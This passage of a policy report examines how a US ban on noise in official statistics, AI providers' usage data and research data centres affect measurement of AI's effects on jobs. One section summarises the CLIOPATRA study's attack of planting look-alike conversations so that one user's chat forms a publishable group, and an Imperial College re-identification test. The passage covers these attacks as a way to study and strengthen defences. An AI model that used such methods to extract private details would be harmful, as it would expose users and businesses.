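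Jarosz and colleagues expect much less detail than in 2020. Officials at the August session pointed out that 1980 was the last time the bureau published data for drawing electoral districts without noise. Those tables had less detail on race and no count of people old enough to vote, and they covered blocks only in some areas.

In September 2026 the administration proposed removing the census questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation, and leaving noncitizens without green cards out of the count, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. Jarosz and colleagues say leaked planning documents present the ban on noise as a reason to drop the questions, and they suspect the order was a pretext. The connection is plausible because a census that asks fewer questions is easier to protect without noise. Whatever the motive, the order has the same effects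 on business data.

### Whether the ban makes statistics more accurate

The department mainly argues that its first duty is to give the public accurate information. George Cook, the bureau's acting director, said that under the order the bureau would "disseminate more or less what it's collected". Supporters add that people can see when a figure is rounded or missing, whereas a figure with noise looks like any other. This argument is stronger against swapping, which the bureau kept secret, than against differential privacy, whose code and settings it published.

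The Association of Public Data Users disputes the claim about accuracy, arguing in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that modern methods are in many cases more accurate than rounding. Which is more accurate depends on how coarse the rounding is and how much noise the agency would have added. Suppose each of 100 counties has 12 businesses that use AI. The table compares Laplace noise, which the order bans, with three methods it allows.

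| Method | Typical error in one county's count of 12 | Total for the 100 counties (true total 1,200) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest 5 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Probabilistic rounding to a multiple of 5 | 2.4 | 1,200, give or take 24 |
| Counting a random half of the records and doubling | 3.5 | 1,200, give or take 35 |
| Noise at an ε of 1 | 1.4 | 1,200, give or take 14 |
| Noise at an ε of 0.1 | 14 | 1,200, give or take 141 |

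At an ε of 1, noise is more accurate than all three legal methods, and at 0.1 it is much worse. Ordinary rounding to the nearest 5 never changes a count by more than 2, while noise at an ε of 1 changes it by more than 3 about 5 percent of the time. But ordinary rounding can introduce a large bias when most counts are small. If each of the 100 counties had only two businesses using AI, every figure would round to zero, and the table would show none of the 200 businesses that adopted AI first.

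Rounding also doesn't solve the problem that led the bureau to adopt differential privacy. Dinur and Nissim's theorem covers rounding errors as well as random ones, so an agency that published enough overlapping counts, each rounded to the nearest 5, would still expose most of the answers in a large dataset. Jarosz and colleagues report that Cook said the bureau still interprets Title 13 as forbidding releases that allow re-identification through reconstruction. The bureau must therefore publish fewer tables or round more heavily. It also needs a new way to decide when to stop publishing, because rounding has no running total like the privacy-loss budget. Hart lists what will replace that total among the questions officials left open in August.

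A week after the order, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines made the same general point in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. He argued that removing a tool doesn't remove the trade-off between privacy, accuracy and detail. Bureau officials largely agree. Michael Hawes, the bureau statistician who chaired the August session, said, "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable."

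Critics also object to how the department made the decision. In *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the Population Association of America and four other professional and data organisations complained of a lack of transparency. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families wrote in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) that the department allowed no public comment and overrode its agencies' technical expertise. The bureau says it gave technical guidance while the department developed the policy. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether the department had enough evidence and had consulted enough experts. According to Jarosz and colleagues, officials at the August session offered anecdotes but no research to support the ban.

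Hawes defended the order by saying that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality is "inherently a policy decision". Hart runs the Data Foundation, a non-profit that takes no position on whether the order should stand. He agrees with Hawes and criticises the bureau's earlier practice, arguing that its staff had long presented the choice of ε as technical, although it is a judgement about how much risk respondents should bear.

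At least three people in the audience replied that the department had chosen the method as well as the priorities. Their objection is persuasive, because the department could have set a maximum error for county counts, or a maximum risk for respondents, and let statisticians find the best way to meet it. The bureau had set its 2020 privacy-loss budget in much this way, starting from an accuracy target. A ban rules out noise even where noise would give the more accurate figure, which is hard to reconcile with putting accuracy first.

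### What the ban means for statistics on AI

The national and state figures on AI use should change little, because the Business Trends and Outlook Survey relies on suppression and rounding instead of noise. The order covers experimental products, including the survey, but the bureau has continued to release results every two weeks.

The ban matters more for tables that would show how local jobs change where businesses adopt AI, because these would have to draw on County Business Patterns or the LEHD records, which relied on noise. In the warehouse county, rounding employment to the nearest 10 would barely protect the automated warehouse, which employs 320 people. Its rival could still work out that the figure is between 310 and 329. Rounding to the nearest 100 would widen that range to between 245 and 354, but the published total would then go from 500 to 400, and readers could conclude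 only that the county had lost between 1 and 199 warehouse jobs. In the earlier example, which used multiplicative noise, the published fall was 88 and the true fall was 80.

A new table that linked AI use to the LEHD records might also be subject to contradictory rules. About a dozen states require noise in products that use their data, and the order forbids it in new products. The bureau's temporary exemption is for products it already publishes, so it may not cover a new table. If it didn't, the bureau would have to leave those states out or renegotiate their agreements first.

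The exemption for research offers a way around this. A bureau economist could estimate the effect of AI on employment by county, protect the estimates with noise and publish them in a working paper with a disclaimer, though the bureau could not publish the same estimates as an official table. Much of the existing evidence on AI from the bureau's confidential records already appears in working papers, so the order probably won't stop that research. But a paper usually covers one period and addresses its authors' questions, whereas a workforce board needs the same figures every year. Hart reports that the bureau is still reviewing how the order applies to joint projects that involve its staff.

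The Bureau of Economic Analysis must follow the order when it publishes its planned figures on the size of the AI industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics belongs to the Labor Department, so the order doesn't stop it from adding noise to its quarterly count of jobs by county and industry. That count is the closest substitute for County Business Patterns, but the bureau already suppresses most of its figures, and it contains no information on AI.

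The change of method could look like an effect of AI. Suppose the warehouse county has 500 workers two years in a row. In the earlier example, multiplicative noise turned 500 into 538. If the bureau then switched to rounding, it would publish 500 for the second year, and the county would appear to have lost 7 percent of its warehouse jobs when it had lost none. The average error across many counties would be close to zero, but a researcher looking for the first places affected by AI would pay most attention to the largest falls, and the switch would have caused some of those. The bureau could reissue an old year's figures under the new method so that researchers could measure the difference, but it would first have to check that nobody could combine the two versions to narrow down a single employer's headcount.

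## Usage records and job reports supplied by companies

Companies that sell AI have records of how their customers use it, and large employers know why they cut jobs. Neither source depends on a sample, so both could fill gaps in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. But the companies decide what to count and what to release. Because there are only a few large AI providers, even a national total can reveal one provider's figures.

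### How a provider turns conversations into statistics

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, regularly publishes statistics called the Anthropic Economic Index, using a method named Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Software turns the answers into lists of numbers, with similar answers close together, and a clustering algorithm groups them. The model then writes a title and short description for each group. For the Economic Index, it also matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US catalogue of what each occupation involves. A conversation about next week's shifts for 60 warehouse pickers might end up in a group called "create staff schedules".

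Tamkin and colleagues use four layers of protection instead of differential privacy, whose formal guarantees they say are hard to apply because the results are free text instead of counts. A model leaves private details out of its summary of each conversation, and again when it describes a group of conversations. The software discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still contains private information, including facts that could identify a 15-person business.

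In an accuracy test, Clio put 94 percent of 19,476 invented conversations with known topics in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

An accuracy of 94 percent is good for common uses of AI but can be poor for rare ones. Suppose there are 20 categories and the errors spread evenly among them. A category that actually makes up 0.1 percent of conversations would gain another 0.3 percent by mistake, so it would look four times as large as it is. Unlike privacy noise, this error doesn't average out when a researcher adds up many places, and it is largest, relative to their size, for uses that are just beginning.

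### Which places and occupations drop out

According to Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for one week of November 2025, the Economic Index covers a country only if the sample contains at least 200 conversations from it, and a region within a country only if the sample contains at least 100 from that region. Conversations that the software filtered out for privacy or could not classify go into a row called "not_classified". As in BTOS tables, a reader can't tell which reason applies.

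Every US state has enough conversations to meet the regional minimum. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives an index of Claude use per head that ranges from 0.21 to 3.82 across the 50 states and the District of Columbia. But the dataset stops at the state level, so it can't show use in the warehouse county. If a quarter of a sample of one million conversations came from the United States, the average county would supply about 80, which is below the minimum. Anthropic could increase the county counts more easily than the Census Bureau can, by drawing a larger sample from records it already holds.

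Minimum counts and missing records can reduce the number of countries that company usage data cover. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) set out to compare 141 countries but could use Anthropic's figures for only 114 of them, Microsoft's for 106 and OpenAI's for 88. Minimum counts explain only part of the loss, because some gaps come from mismatched country names or missing economic data. OpenAI's figures also only ranked countries by ChatGPT use per head, so they don't show how much more one country uses it than another.

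OpenAI's research on ChatGPT also uses models to classify conversations. In a 2025 study, company staff and outside economists matched some users to employment records as well, in a restricted setting that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

Company data can hide small occupations within larger groups. When Anthropic (2026) charted how much of their work people in each occupation thought AI could do, it merged occupations with few respondents into others with similar exposure to AI. Construction, food preparation, and transport and material moving, the group that includes most warehouse workers, were under-represented among both the respondents and Claude's users in general, so there are few records for these jobs even before anyone applies a privacy rule.

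Anthropic also differs from the Census Bureau in how it treats hidden figures that readers could work out by subtraction. The Bureau hides a second cell to protect the first. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70 percent show low frustration and 29 percent medium. The remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if the table omits that row. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That rule is defensible for conversations from unknown people but would be weak for a table of businesses, whose names and addresses are public.

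### How well the protection holds

Requiring a minimum number of accounts protects an individual better than an employer. If 60 people at the automated warehouse each use their own Claude account to plan the same picking system, their conversations could pass a minimum of 50 accounts and form a separate group. The model that checks the descriptions would then be the only safeguard against revealing the warehouse's plans to its rivals.

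Outsiders have started to test such systems. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone might extract private information from Clio's summaries. An attacker could plant conversations that resemble a target's, so that the target's conversation lands in a group large enough to publish but with only one real person in it. Anthropic considers this possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, because the attacker would have to plant the conversations before knowing when the company would take its sample or what it would ask.

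In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credit to try to identify users from a set of published results. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in response. The result is reassuring about individual users, but the data came only from personal accounts, so the test doesn't show whether a company that built its own tool could be identified.

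Google has developed a differentially private alternative called Urania (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It adds noise when it forms groups of conversations, counts their members and picks the keywords that describe them. The model that writes each summary receives only those keywords, so it can't repeat a private detail from a conversation. In a test on a public collection of chatbot conversations, strengthening the privacy guarantee by lowering the total ε from about 17 to about 5 cut the number of groups from roughly 3,700 to 300. Of the topics found by a version without noise, the share that survived fell from 72 to 8 percent.

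Even the first step, from an ε of about 17 to about 14, left only 46 percent of the topics. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Models that compared the two sets of summaries rated the private ones better in 62 to 70 percent of cases. A summary can therefore read well even when the method has lost most of the unusual uses, which are the ones that would reveal a new kind of automation.

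Google has since applied the method to real users. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini models. It reports on about 800 groups, each with at least 50 conversations, despite a total ε of only 0.04. Such a small ε was probably possible because the conversations were sampled at random from a much larger pool, so an outsider can't be sure that any given conversation was included. The noise was still too large for precise comparisons of the language people used in different kinds of request.

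That guarantee applies to each conversation separately rather than to all the conversations from one person or company. For an employer whose staff supplied 1,000 of the conversations, the combined ε could be as high as 40, which guarantees almost no privacy.

### What usage records cannot show

A provider's records show users' requests but not their employers. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used a model to classify whether people were working for a small business or as professionals. The model could not do this for most groups, and for pictures of products it left nearly nine in ten unclassified, even though such products are presumably often for sale.

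The tasks people give an AI are a poor guide to their jobs. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their Claude sessions. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions, because managers also use Claude to write, analyse and program. A task-based statistic on "AI use in management" would miss most of those managers' use of Claude.

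The number of conversations doesn't measure the amount of work. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of messages in Claude's chat products but one instruction in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. If a company moved its writing from chat to Claude Code, the number of messages would fall even though the AI was doing more on its own.

The largest gap is business customers' accounts. Tamkin and colleagues' sample and Anthropic's 2026 research data both left them out. The Economic Index does include requests that companies' software sends directly to Claude, but only as a worldwide total. If the automated warehouse runs its scheduling that way, its use does not appear in any state's figures. Yin and Ogut found that consumer and business data from one company pointed to opposite effects on employment, which suggests that leaving out either type of customer could change a study's conclusion.

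Usage records can't show what happened to jobs. In the linked survey, 10 percent of respondents thought it likely that they would lose their job within a year, and 38 percent of those gave AI as a reason. But these are expectations, and the respondents are unusual. About 30 percent work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers, and only 12 percent are women. The sample probably excludes people who had already lost a job to AI and stopped using Claude. Anthropic expects AI's economic effects to appear in employment and productivity statistics as much as in its own logs.

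### The Labor Department's agreements

Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* reports that the department has signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. The companies are to share data on how businesses use AI and how they expect adoption to develop. "The government does not have the data," the acting Labor Secretary, Keith Sonderling, told Axios in 2026, and he promised to publish the findings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would use the data to supplement its surveys, whose response rates have fallen sharply.

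The agreements are voluntary, and a memorandum of understanding usually creates no duty that a court would enforce. Axios does not report which figures the companies must supply or what promise of confidentiality they received. If the bureau collects the data for statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality, CIPSEA limits what anyone can do with them. Without a pledge, the companies would have to rely on the memorandums for protection.

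### How a national total reveals a competitor

Suppose three companies supply their monthly number of work-related conversations in the United States. Company A has 500 million, B has 300 million and C has 40 million, and the department publishes the total of 840 million. B can subtract its own 300 million and learn that A and C have 540 million between them. If B knows that C has between 20 and 60 million, it can work out that A has between 480 and 520 million, which is within 4 percent of the true figure. The total would fail the p-percent rule with p at 10.

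Warehouse tables have this problem in small counties, where an agency can often solve it by publishing the state's figure instead. That doesn't work for a national total, because there is no larger figure to merge it into. The agency also can't hide who contributed, since Sonderling has already named four of the companies.

Percentages can reveal as much as totals. Suppose companies A and B publish the share of their conversations that involve writing, 20 percent for A and 30 percent for B, and the government publishes a combined figure of 23.75 percent. The combined figure is an average weighted by volume, so anyone can work out that A has 62.5 percent of the two companies' conversations. B, which knows it has 300 million conversations, can then calculate that A has 500 million.

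Rounding the combined figure to 24 percent would widen B's estimate of A to between about 370 and 560 million. But if the government published the same comparison for coding, research and translation every month, B could combine the figures and narrow the range again. An unweighted average would reveal no volumes, but it would give C's 40 million conversations the same weight as A's 500 million, so it wouldn't describe how Americans use AI.

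Differential privacy would not solve the problem, because noise large enough to hide A would exceed half of the total. The agency could ask the companies for permission to publish, as agencies sometimes do for cells that risk disclosure. This is practical with four companies, but it gives each of them a veto.

### The voluntary scheme in Congress

The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd, would make such sharing a permanent programme under the Labor Secretary, run through the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI providers and their business customers could submit statistics, at least 91 days old, on which tasks people use AI for, broken down by state or metropolitan area, by age range and over time. The department would publish the combined results in a public database and report to Congress every year. The *Workforce Transparency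 Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, says the results should reach researchers, businesses and local governments as well as federal agencies.

The bill bars participants from submitting trade secrets, anything a contract prevents them from disclosing, and information that someone could reasonably link to an individual. Submissions must not "reasonably permit the identification" of a particular person, household or employer. The data would also be exempt from freedom of information requests, and agencies could not hold a company's refusal to take part against it.

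These limits would protect workers and customers well, but they would prevent the department from connecting a company's use of AI to its later employment. None of the four kinds of data the bill lists includes jobs, pay or layoffs. It is also hard to see how a business customer could submit figures about its own use without identifying a particular employer, namely itself.

The protection for the providers is weaker. The department must not attribute any figure to a specific participant, but publishing the total of 840 million wouldn't attribute anything to A. Publishing the total would still be a disclosure under the Census Bureau's definition. The bill sets no minimum number of contributors and leaves such details to regulations and non-binding guidance, both due within 180 days of enactment.

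### Compulsory reports on layoffs

The second bill would require companies to report on jobs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) covers publicly traded companies and federal agencies, and the Labor Department could extend it to large private companies. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, they would have to report four numbers for the United States, each with industry codes:

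- people they laid off because AI replaced or automated their work
- people they hired because of AI
- positions they decided not to refill because of AI
- people they are retraining because of AI

In each case, the bill counts only changes "substantially due" to AI, or to replacement or automation by it. The department would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the end of the quarter. The law firm Jackson Lewis describes almost the same requirements in the version senators introduced in late 2025.

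Whoever interprets "substantially due" determines what gets reported. Suppose a listed company automates a warehouse and cuts its workforce there from 400 to 320 by laying off 30 people and not replacing 50 who left. The company could report 30 layoffs and 50 unfilled positions, or attribute the whole change to a reorganisation and report nothing. Both reports might be honest, because the company reorganised the warehouse around the new system. The House text sets no penalty for an inaccurate report.

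The bill asks for industry codes but not for states or counties. If a county lost 80 warehouse jobs, the report would include them only in a national figure for warehousing, and the county's workforce board couldn't tell from it that the losses were local.

The bill is also weak on confidentiality. It tells the Labor Department to protect the proprietary and personal information of private companies but makes no similar provision for publicly traded ones. If "the data underlying such reports" means each company's answers, the public could read that a named company had replaced 30 people with AI. The bill also allows the department to collect the answers through a Census Bureau survey and requires the bureau to share them. It doesn't explain how the bureau could share the answers, or how the department could publish them, without breaking the Title 13 confidentiality promise that covers the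 bureau's surveys.

Since March 2025, New York's form for the advance notice that larger employers must give before mass layoffs has asked whether automation is a reason and, if so, whether AI is. Press reports over the first year found no employer that had ticked the box. The state publishes these notices under the employer's name, so an employer that ticks the box risks bad publicity and gains nothing. By contrast, about 2 percent of AI-using businesses told the Census Bureau in confidence that AI had reduced their headcount. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because many of those reductions were probably too small to require a notice or happened without layoffs.

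| Source | Who reports | What they report | Compulsory? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Department agreements | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and others | Business use of AI and expected adoption | No | Signed |
| Workforce Transparency Act | AI providers and business customers that volunteer | AI use by task, place, age and time | No | Bill, apparently not enacted |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Listed companies and federal agencies | Layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining due to AI | Yes | Bill in both chambers, apparently not enacted |
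| New York layoff notices | Employers planning mass layoffs | Whether AI is a reason | Yes | In force |

### Trade secrets, contracts and the power to choose

Companies hold back such data mainly because of confidentiality and competition. The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, a briefing by a business membership organisation, advises members to consider how they would protect trade secrets, personnel records and customer information before sharing anything. Tamkin and colleagues, who work for an AI provider, admit that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data even when this would serve the public interest.

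The example of the three companies shows that the worry about trade secrets has some basis, at least for volumes. But providers disclose volumes when the numbers are flattering. Tucker-Ray and colleagues report that Gemini gained 10 million users within a week of Google's launch of a new image model, and that people had made more than 50 billion images by May 2026. The worry has even less basis for the mix of tasks, which Anthropic publishes by state.

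Customer contracts are a better reason to withhold data, because a hospital or a warehouse that buys AI didn't agree to appear in anyone's statistics. But the provider usually writes the contract. Under the Workforce Transparency Act, data don't qualify if they disclose information that the provider "has contractually defined as confidential", and participants must also leave out anything they have promised to protect in their own policies. A provider could therefore remove any subject from the statistics by changing its standard terms.

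The Conference Board also warns that companies with the most sensitive effects on their workforce may decline to take part. Suppose AI has led four of ten large employers, each with 100,000 workers, to cut 5,000 jobs each. The true loss across the ten is 2 percent. If three of those four decline to report, the loss among the remaining seven is 0.7 percent. That figure also comes entirely from one company's cuts, so an agency applying its usual rules would have to withhold it.

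Companies also influence the results in less obvious ways. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran studies for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and gave them only the finished statistics. Its staff first reviewed every group and removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of them, to protect privacy and to avoid explaining how users had got around safeguards. The researchers were free to publish unwelcome findings, and Anthropic released the same data to the public. Anthropic intervened fairly lightly, but the studies left out all business accounts, which probably affected the results far more than the editing did.

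No US federal law requires AI providers to open their usage records to researchers, as European rules do for the largest online platforms. But the companies object mostly to publication and to rivals seeing their data. Those objections are much weaker when the data goes to a statistical agency that the law binds to secrecy, as employers' payroll filings already do. If reporting to the agency were compulsory, companies could no longer choose whether to take part, but they would still control how usage is classified. If a provider's model labels warehouse scheduling as "general planning", the agency can't correct the error without seeing the conversations. Under the Workforce Transparency Act, it could go to court only over a "knowing and willful misrepresentation".

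## How researchers get access to confidential records, and how well it works

Published tables can't show whether the warehouses that adopted AI are the ones that cut jobs. To find out, a researcher needs microdata, the records behind the tables. In the United States, outside researchers can analyse these records at the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), a network of secure sites that the Census Bureau runs with universities and other institutions. The network had 37 sites in February 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*.

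At these centres, the bureau protects respondents mainly by controlling who uses the records, for what purpose, and which results they can take out. The centres have become more important since the Commerce Department banned adding noise to data, because public tables may lose detail.

### Which AI records are available

Researchers can apply for the individual answers to both main surveys of AI use. The table draws on the entries for the *Annual Business Survey* and the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* in the federal catalogue of confidential data, which the National Science Foundation hosts.

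| | Annual Business Survey | BTOS |
|---|---|---|
| Years available | 2018–2024 | 2020–2025 |
| Most detailed location | County and zip code | Metropolitan area |

The BTOS file covers less of the AI boom than its dates suggest, because the records for 2020 to 2022 come largely from an earlier survey about the pandemic. Boettcher explains that a new version of the survey, introduced in September 2023, added the AI questions and began to cover companies with several locations. The catalogue still describes BTOS as a survey of single-location businesses. BTOS has no public file of individual answers, and NSF lists the research data centres as the only way to use them. Researchers may not use the records for profit or to enforce laws.

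The Annual Business Survey is easier to combine with other sources because its records carry employer tax numbers and the bureau's own company identifiers. The survey also includes the largest companies every time, and these dominate many of the cells that agencies suppress.

Researchers often request many files at once. One application on the NSF portal asks for about 40 datasets, including both AI surveys and the Longitudinal Business Database. An economist might want to know, for example, whether warehouses whose owners adopted AI lost more jobs than similar warehouses. An AI survey would supply the owners' answers about AI, and the Longitudinal Business Database would supply employment at each site. For a chain, the economist still couldn't tell which warehouses had adopted AI, because the survey collects answers by company rather than by site.

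### Getting approved

The economist applies through a portal that serves the 16 main federal statistical agencies. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) manages the portal, which opened in December 2022. It had received 1,191 applications by the end of 2025, including 317 that year, according to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The table shows how many days agencies took to review an application.

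| Data requested | Average in 2025 | Average since launch | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency's data | 53 | 75 | 84 |
| Several agencies' data | 129 | 115 | 168 |
| Data that also need approval from outside the system, such as from a state | Not published | 196 | None |

The averages are within the limits, but they leave out withdrawn applications, including those the portal withdraws after six months without activity. A project using the LEHD records to follow displaced workers would probably be in the slowest group, because states supply those records.

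The project also has to benefit the Census Bureau's own data programmes. For example, the economist might offer to check how well companies' answers about AI agree with other records. Most of the bureau's business data contain federal tax information, so it and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) apply further criteria.

After approval, the economist needs Special Sworn Status from the Census Bureau. Under the bureau's rules in *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), applicants must have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years. Sworn researchers must keep confidential information secret for life and face the same criminal penalties as the bureau's employees for disclosing it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) tells its own applicants that the background check can take several months.

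If agency review takes 53 days, the background check 90 and the final check of results 42, the economist will wait about six months. If the need for state approval lengthens the review to 196 days, the wait grows to almost eleven months. Over a similar period up to October 2026, AI use among US businesses grew by about 40%. The centres are therefore better suited to studying AI's past effects on jobs than to giving early warning of current ones.

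### Working on a locked system

The records never leave the Census Bureau's computer centre in Bowie, Maryland. According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*, researchers work with them on terminals that display results but can't store data. The terminals have no internet connection, cameras monitor the room, and staff log everything users do. Researchers can use standard statistical software such as R, Stata and Python, but can't send job descriptions to an online AI model for classification.

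The researcher also can't copy files onto the system. If the economist wants to add a commercial dataset of job advertisements that mention AI, the bureau's staff must upload it, and the dataset's owner must sign an agreement. Any data not listed in the original proposal need separate approval.

Some researchers can work from home. Under the Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*, new researchers must start in a physical centre, every dataset in the project must be eligible, and an administrator must inspect the home workspace by video at least once a year. Most Census Bureau data are eligible, including most data with tax information. The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't allow remote access to its data, so if a project added one of its files, the whole team would have to return to the centre.

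Approval covers a specific question. The handbook describes casual browsing of confidential data as illegal, and the bureau rarely lets a project expand its scope. An economist approved to study warehouses who notices an unexpected fall in employment at AI-using hospitals can't simply switch to studying hospitals. These restrictions stop people from looking up a competitor or neighbour, but they also make it harder to find effects nobody predicted, which matters for a technology that is changing quickly.

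### Checking results before they leave

Researchers may not take out any result, even a handwritten note, until the bureau has checked it. They submit the results, a description of the records behind each one, and statistics on how many businesses contributed and how much the largest ones account for. Each sample of business records must contain a minimum number of firms and establishments and pass a test for concentration. The check usually takes at least six weeks. If the economist only needs to tell a conference that AI users cut more jobs and that the difference is statistically significant, a faster process can clear the direction of the effect without its size.

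The reviewers also look at samples that a reader could work out by comparing results. Suppose a paper reports that 50 warehouses employ an average of 84.0 people. A revised version drops one warehouse and gives an average of 79.2 for the other 49. A reader can calculate

50 × 84.0 − 49 × 79.2 = 319.2

Allowing for rounding, the dropped warehouse must employ between 315 and 324 people. Comparing the two averages reveals this even though each one covers many warehouses.

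The bureau tracks what each project has already released, so researchers can't avoid extra scrutiny by splitting a large request into small ones. The risk of disclosure is harder to control when two teams use the same survey and publish similar averages for slightly different samples. Unlike a privacy-loss budget, tracking doesn't give reviewers a total for how much all the published papers together reveal about one company.

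Reviewers are stricter with local results. The handbook treats estimates for any area with fewer people than Wyoming, the least populous state, as high-risk. Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people, so the rule covers most US counties. Reviewers often require noise in such estimates and design it case by case, which can add a lot of time. They can still require noise because the Commerce Department's ban exempts outside researchers' papers.

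The bureau also requires projects to focus on results from statistical models rather than tables, and it won't release large tables that the approved proposal didn't describe. The economist could publish an estimate of how AI adoption affects warehouse employment across the country, but would struggle to publish employment by county for a workforce board. The centres therefore can't replace the local tables that a ban on noise might remove.

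Confidential records can answer questions that published tables can't. Bonney and colleagues used individual BTOS answers to show that businesses which used AI more widely tended to perform better, and that workers sometimes used AI when their company had not adopted it. But several members of that team work for the Census Bureau, so their success is weak evidence of how easily an outside researcher could do the same.

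### The Five Safes in the United States, Britain and France

Many data services use a framework called the Five Safes to describe how they protect data. The table applies the definitions from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) to the economist's project.

| Element | What ONS requires | In the US project |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Trained and accredited researchers | The economist passes a background check and swears secrecy |
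| Safe projects | Ethical research that benefits the public | The study has to benefit the bureau's data programmes |
| Safe settings | Secure technology and approved locations | A research data centre or an inspected home office |
| Safe data | Records without direct identifiers | Records may include an employer number and zip code |
| Safe outputs | Checks that results identify nobody | Minimum sample sizes, concentration tests and sometimes noise |

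An agency can relax one element if the others are strong enough. With business records, making the data safe is the hardest part. Removing a company's name does little to hide its identity if the record still shows a warehouse with 320 workers in a known zip code, and removing the zip code and headcount would make the record useless for studying local jobs. An agency that shares business records therefore has to rely more on the other four elements.

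The UK's Secure Research Service accredits researchers and their projects under the Digital Economy Act 2017. A panel oversees the system, and anyone can check the UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* to see which researchers and projects have approval. By default, the service must make each dataset available to every accredited researcher. The Office for National Statistics considers restricting a file to particular projects only if there is a clear plan to open it later or strong evidence that the research will help government priorities. The same rule would be useful for AI companies' records because it would stop a company from sharing data only with the research teams it prefers.

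The UK service also prioritizes data needed for a specific, high-impact project over data that might be useful later. This saves staff time, but it could delay AI records until a research team has designed a study.

More than 70 projects use a linked dataset that connects people's education to their later employment and earnings, and more than 15 use another that connects children's education and health records, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)*. A file linking AI adoption to later employment would serve a similar purpose.

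The future of the Secure Research Service looks safer than that of the Integrated Data Service, a newer government platform. In its *Important update on the Future of the Secure Research Service*, ONS promised to run the older service indefinitely but said the Integrated Data Service had stopped accepting applications for external research. Researchers already using the newer platform had to wait to learn what would happen to their projects.

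France's secure data centre, CASD, installs a special terminal at the researcher's own institution. Researchers unlock it with a smart card and a fingerprint. The records stay on CASD's servers, and nothing can leave without a check. Researchers far from a physical centre get the same access as those nearby, whereas the American system still makes newcomers travel to one of its sites. The terminal also gives CASD more control than the American remote option, in which researchers use their own computers.

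A system with few recorded breaches may still be unsafe. American researchers must report a suspected breach immediately, but nobody might notice if two published averages together revealed a warehouse's headcount. Records of lost badges and unauthorised users are better evidence about safe people and settings than about safe outputs.

### Who can afford access, and whether agencies can cope

The Census Bureau doesn't charge researchers directly, but the research centres can. The University of Pennsylvania's *Data Access Fees* gives a customary price of $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year for researchers whose institutions are not members, while the university's own researchers pay nothing. On 24 June 2026, the NSF portal received a business-data application for a 60-month project. At Pennsylvania's prices, a project of that length would cost a researcher from a non-member institution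 $75,000 to $100,000.

Some agencies add their own fees. According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees*, the National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 per project and may charge another $1,800 for sworn status. The Bureau of Economic Analysis collects its first fee when it approves a project, before the background check.

State and local governments may also apply, but a county workforce board would need money, a trained analyst and a research proposal that benefits the bureau. After months of waiting, it would receive checked estimates rather than a current list of industries losing jobs. Researchers at wealthy universities can use the system more easily, but they may not study the questions that local officials need answered.

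Agencies were already short of staff before the ban on noise. During 2025, four of them paused or limited access:

- The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended all but six of its restricted datasets and cancelled most projects that used the others. The six it kept account for about 80 percent of applications for its restricted data.
- The National Center for Education Statistics stopped reviewing new applications.
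- The Center for Behavioral Health Statistics and Quality did the same, though it expected to resume in January 2026.
- The IRS's statistics division postponed its annual application round because a hiring freeze had left projects it approved in 2024 on hold.

NCSES reports that its averages for 2025 reflect these pauses, so they may not show how quickly a fully staffed system would work. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) found that statistical agencies had substantially fewer staff and less buying power than in early 2025, although several had resumed hiring.

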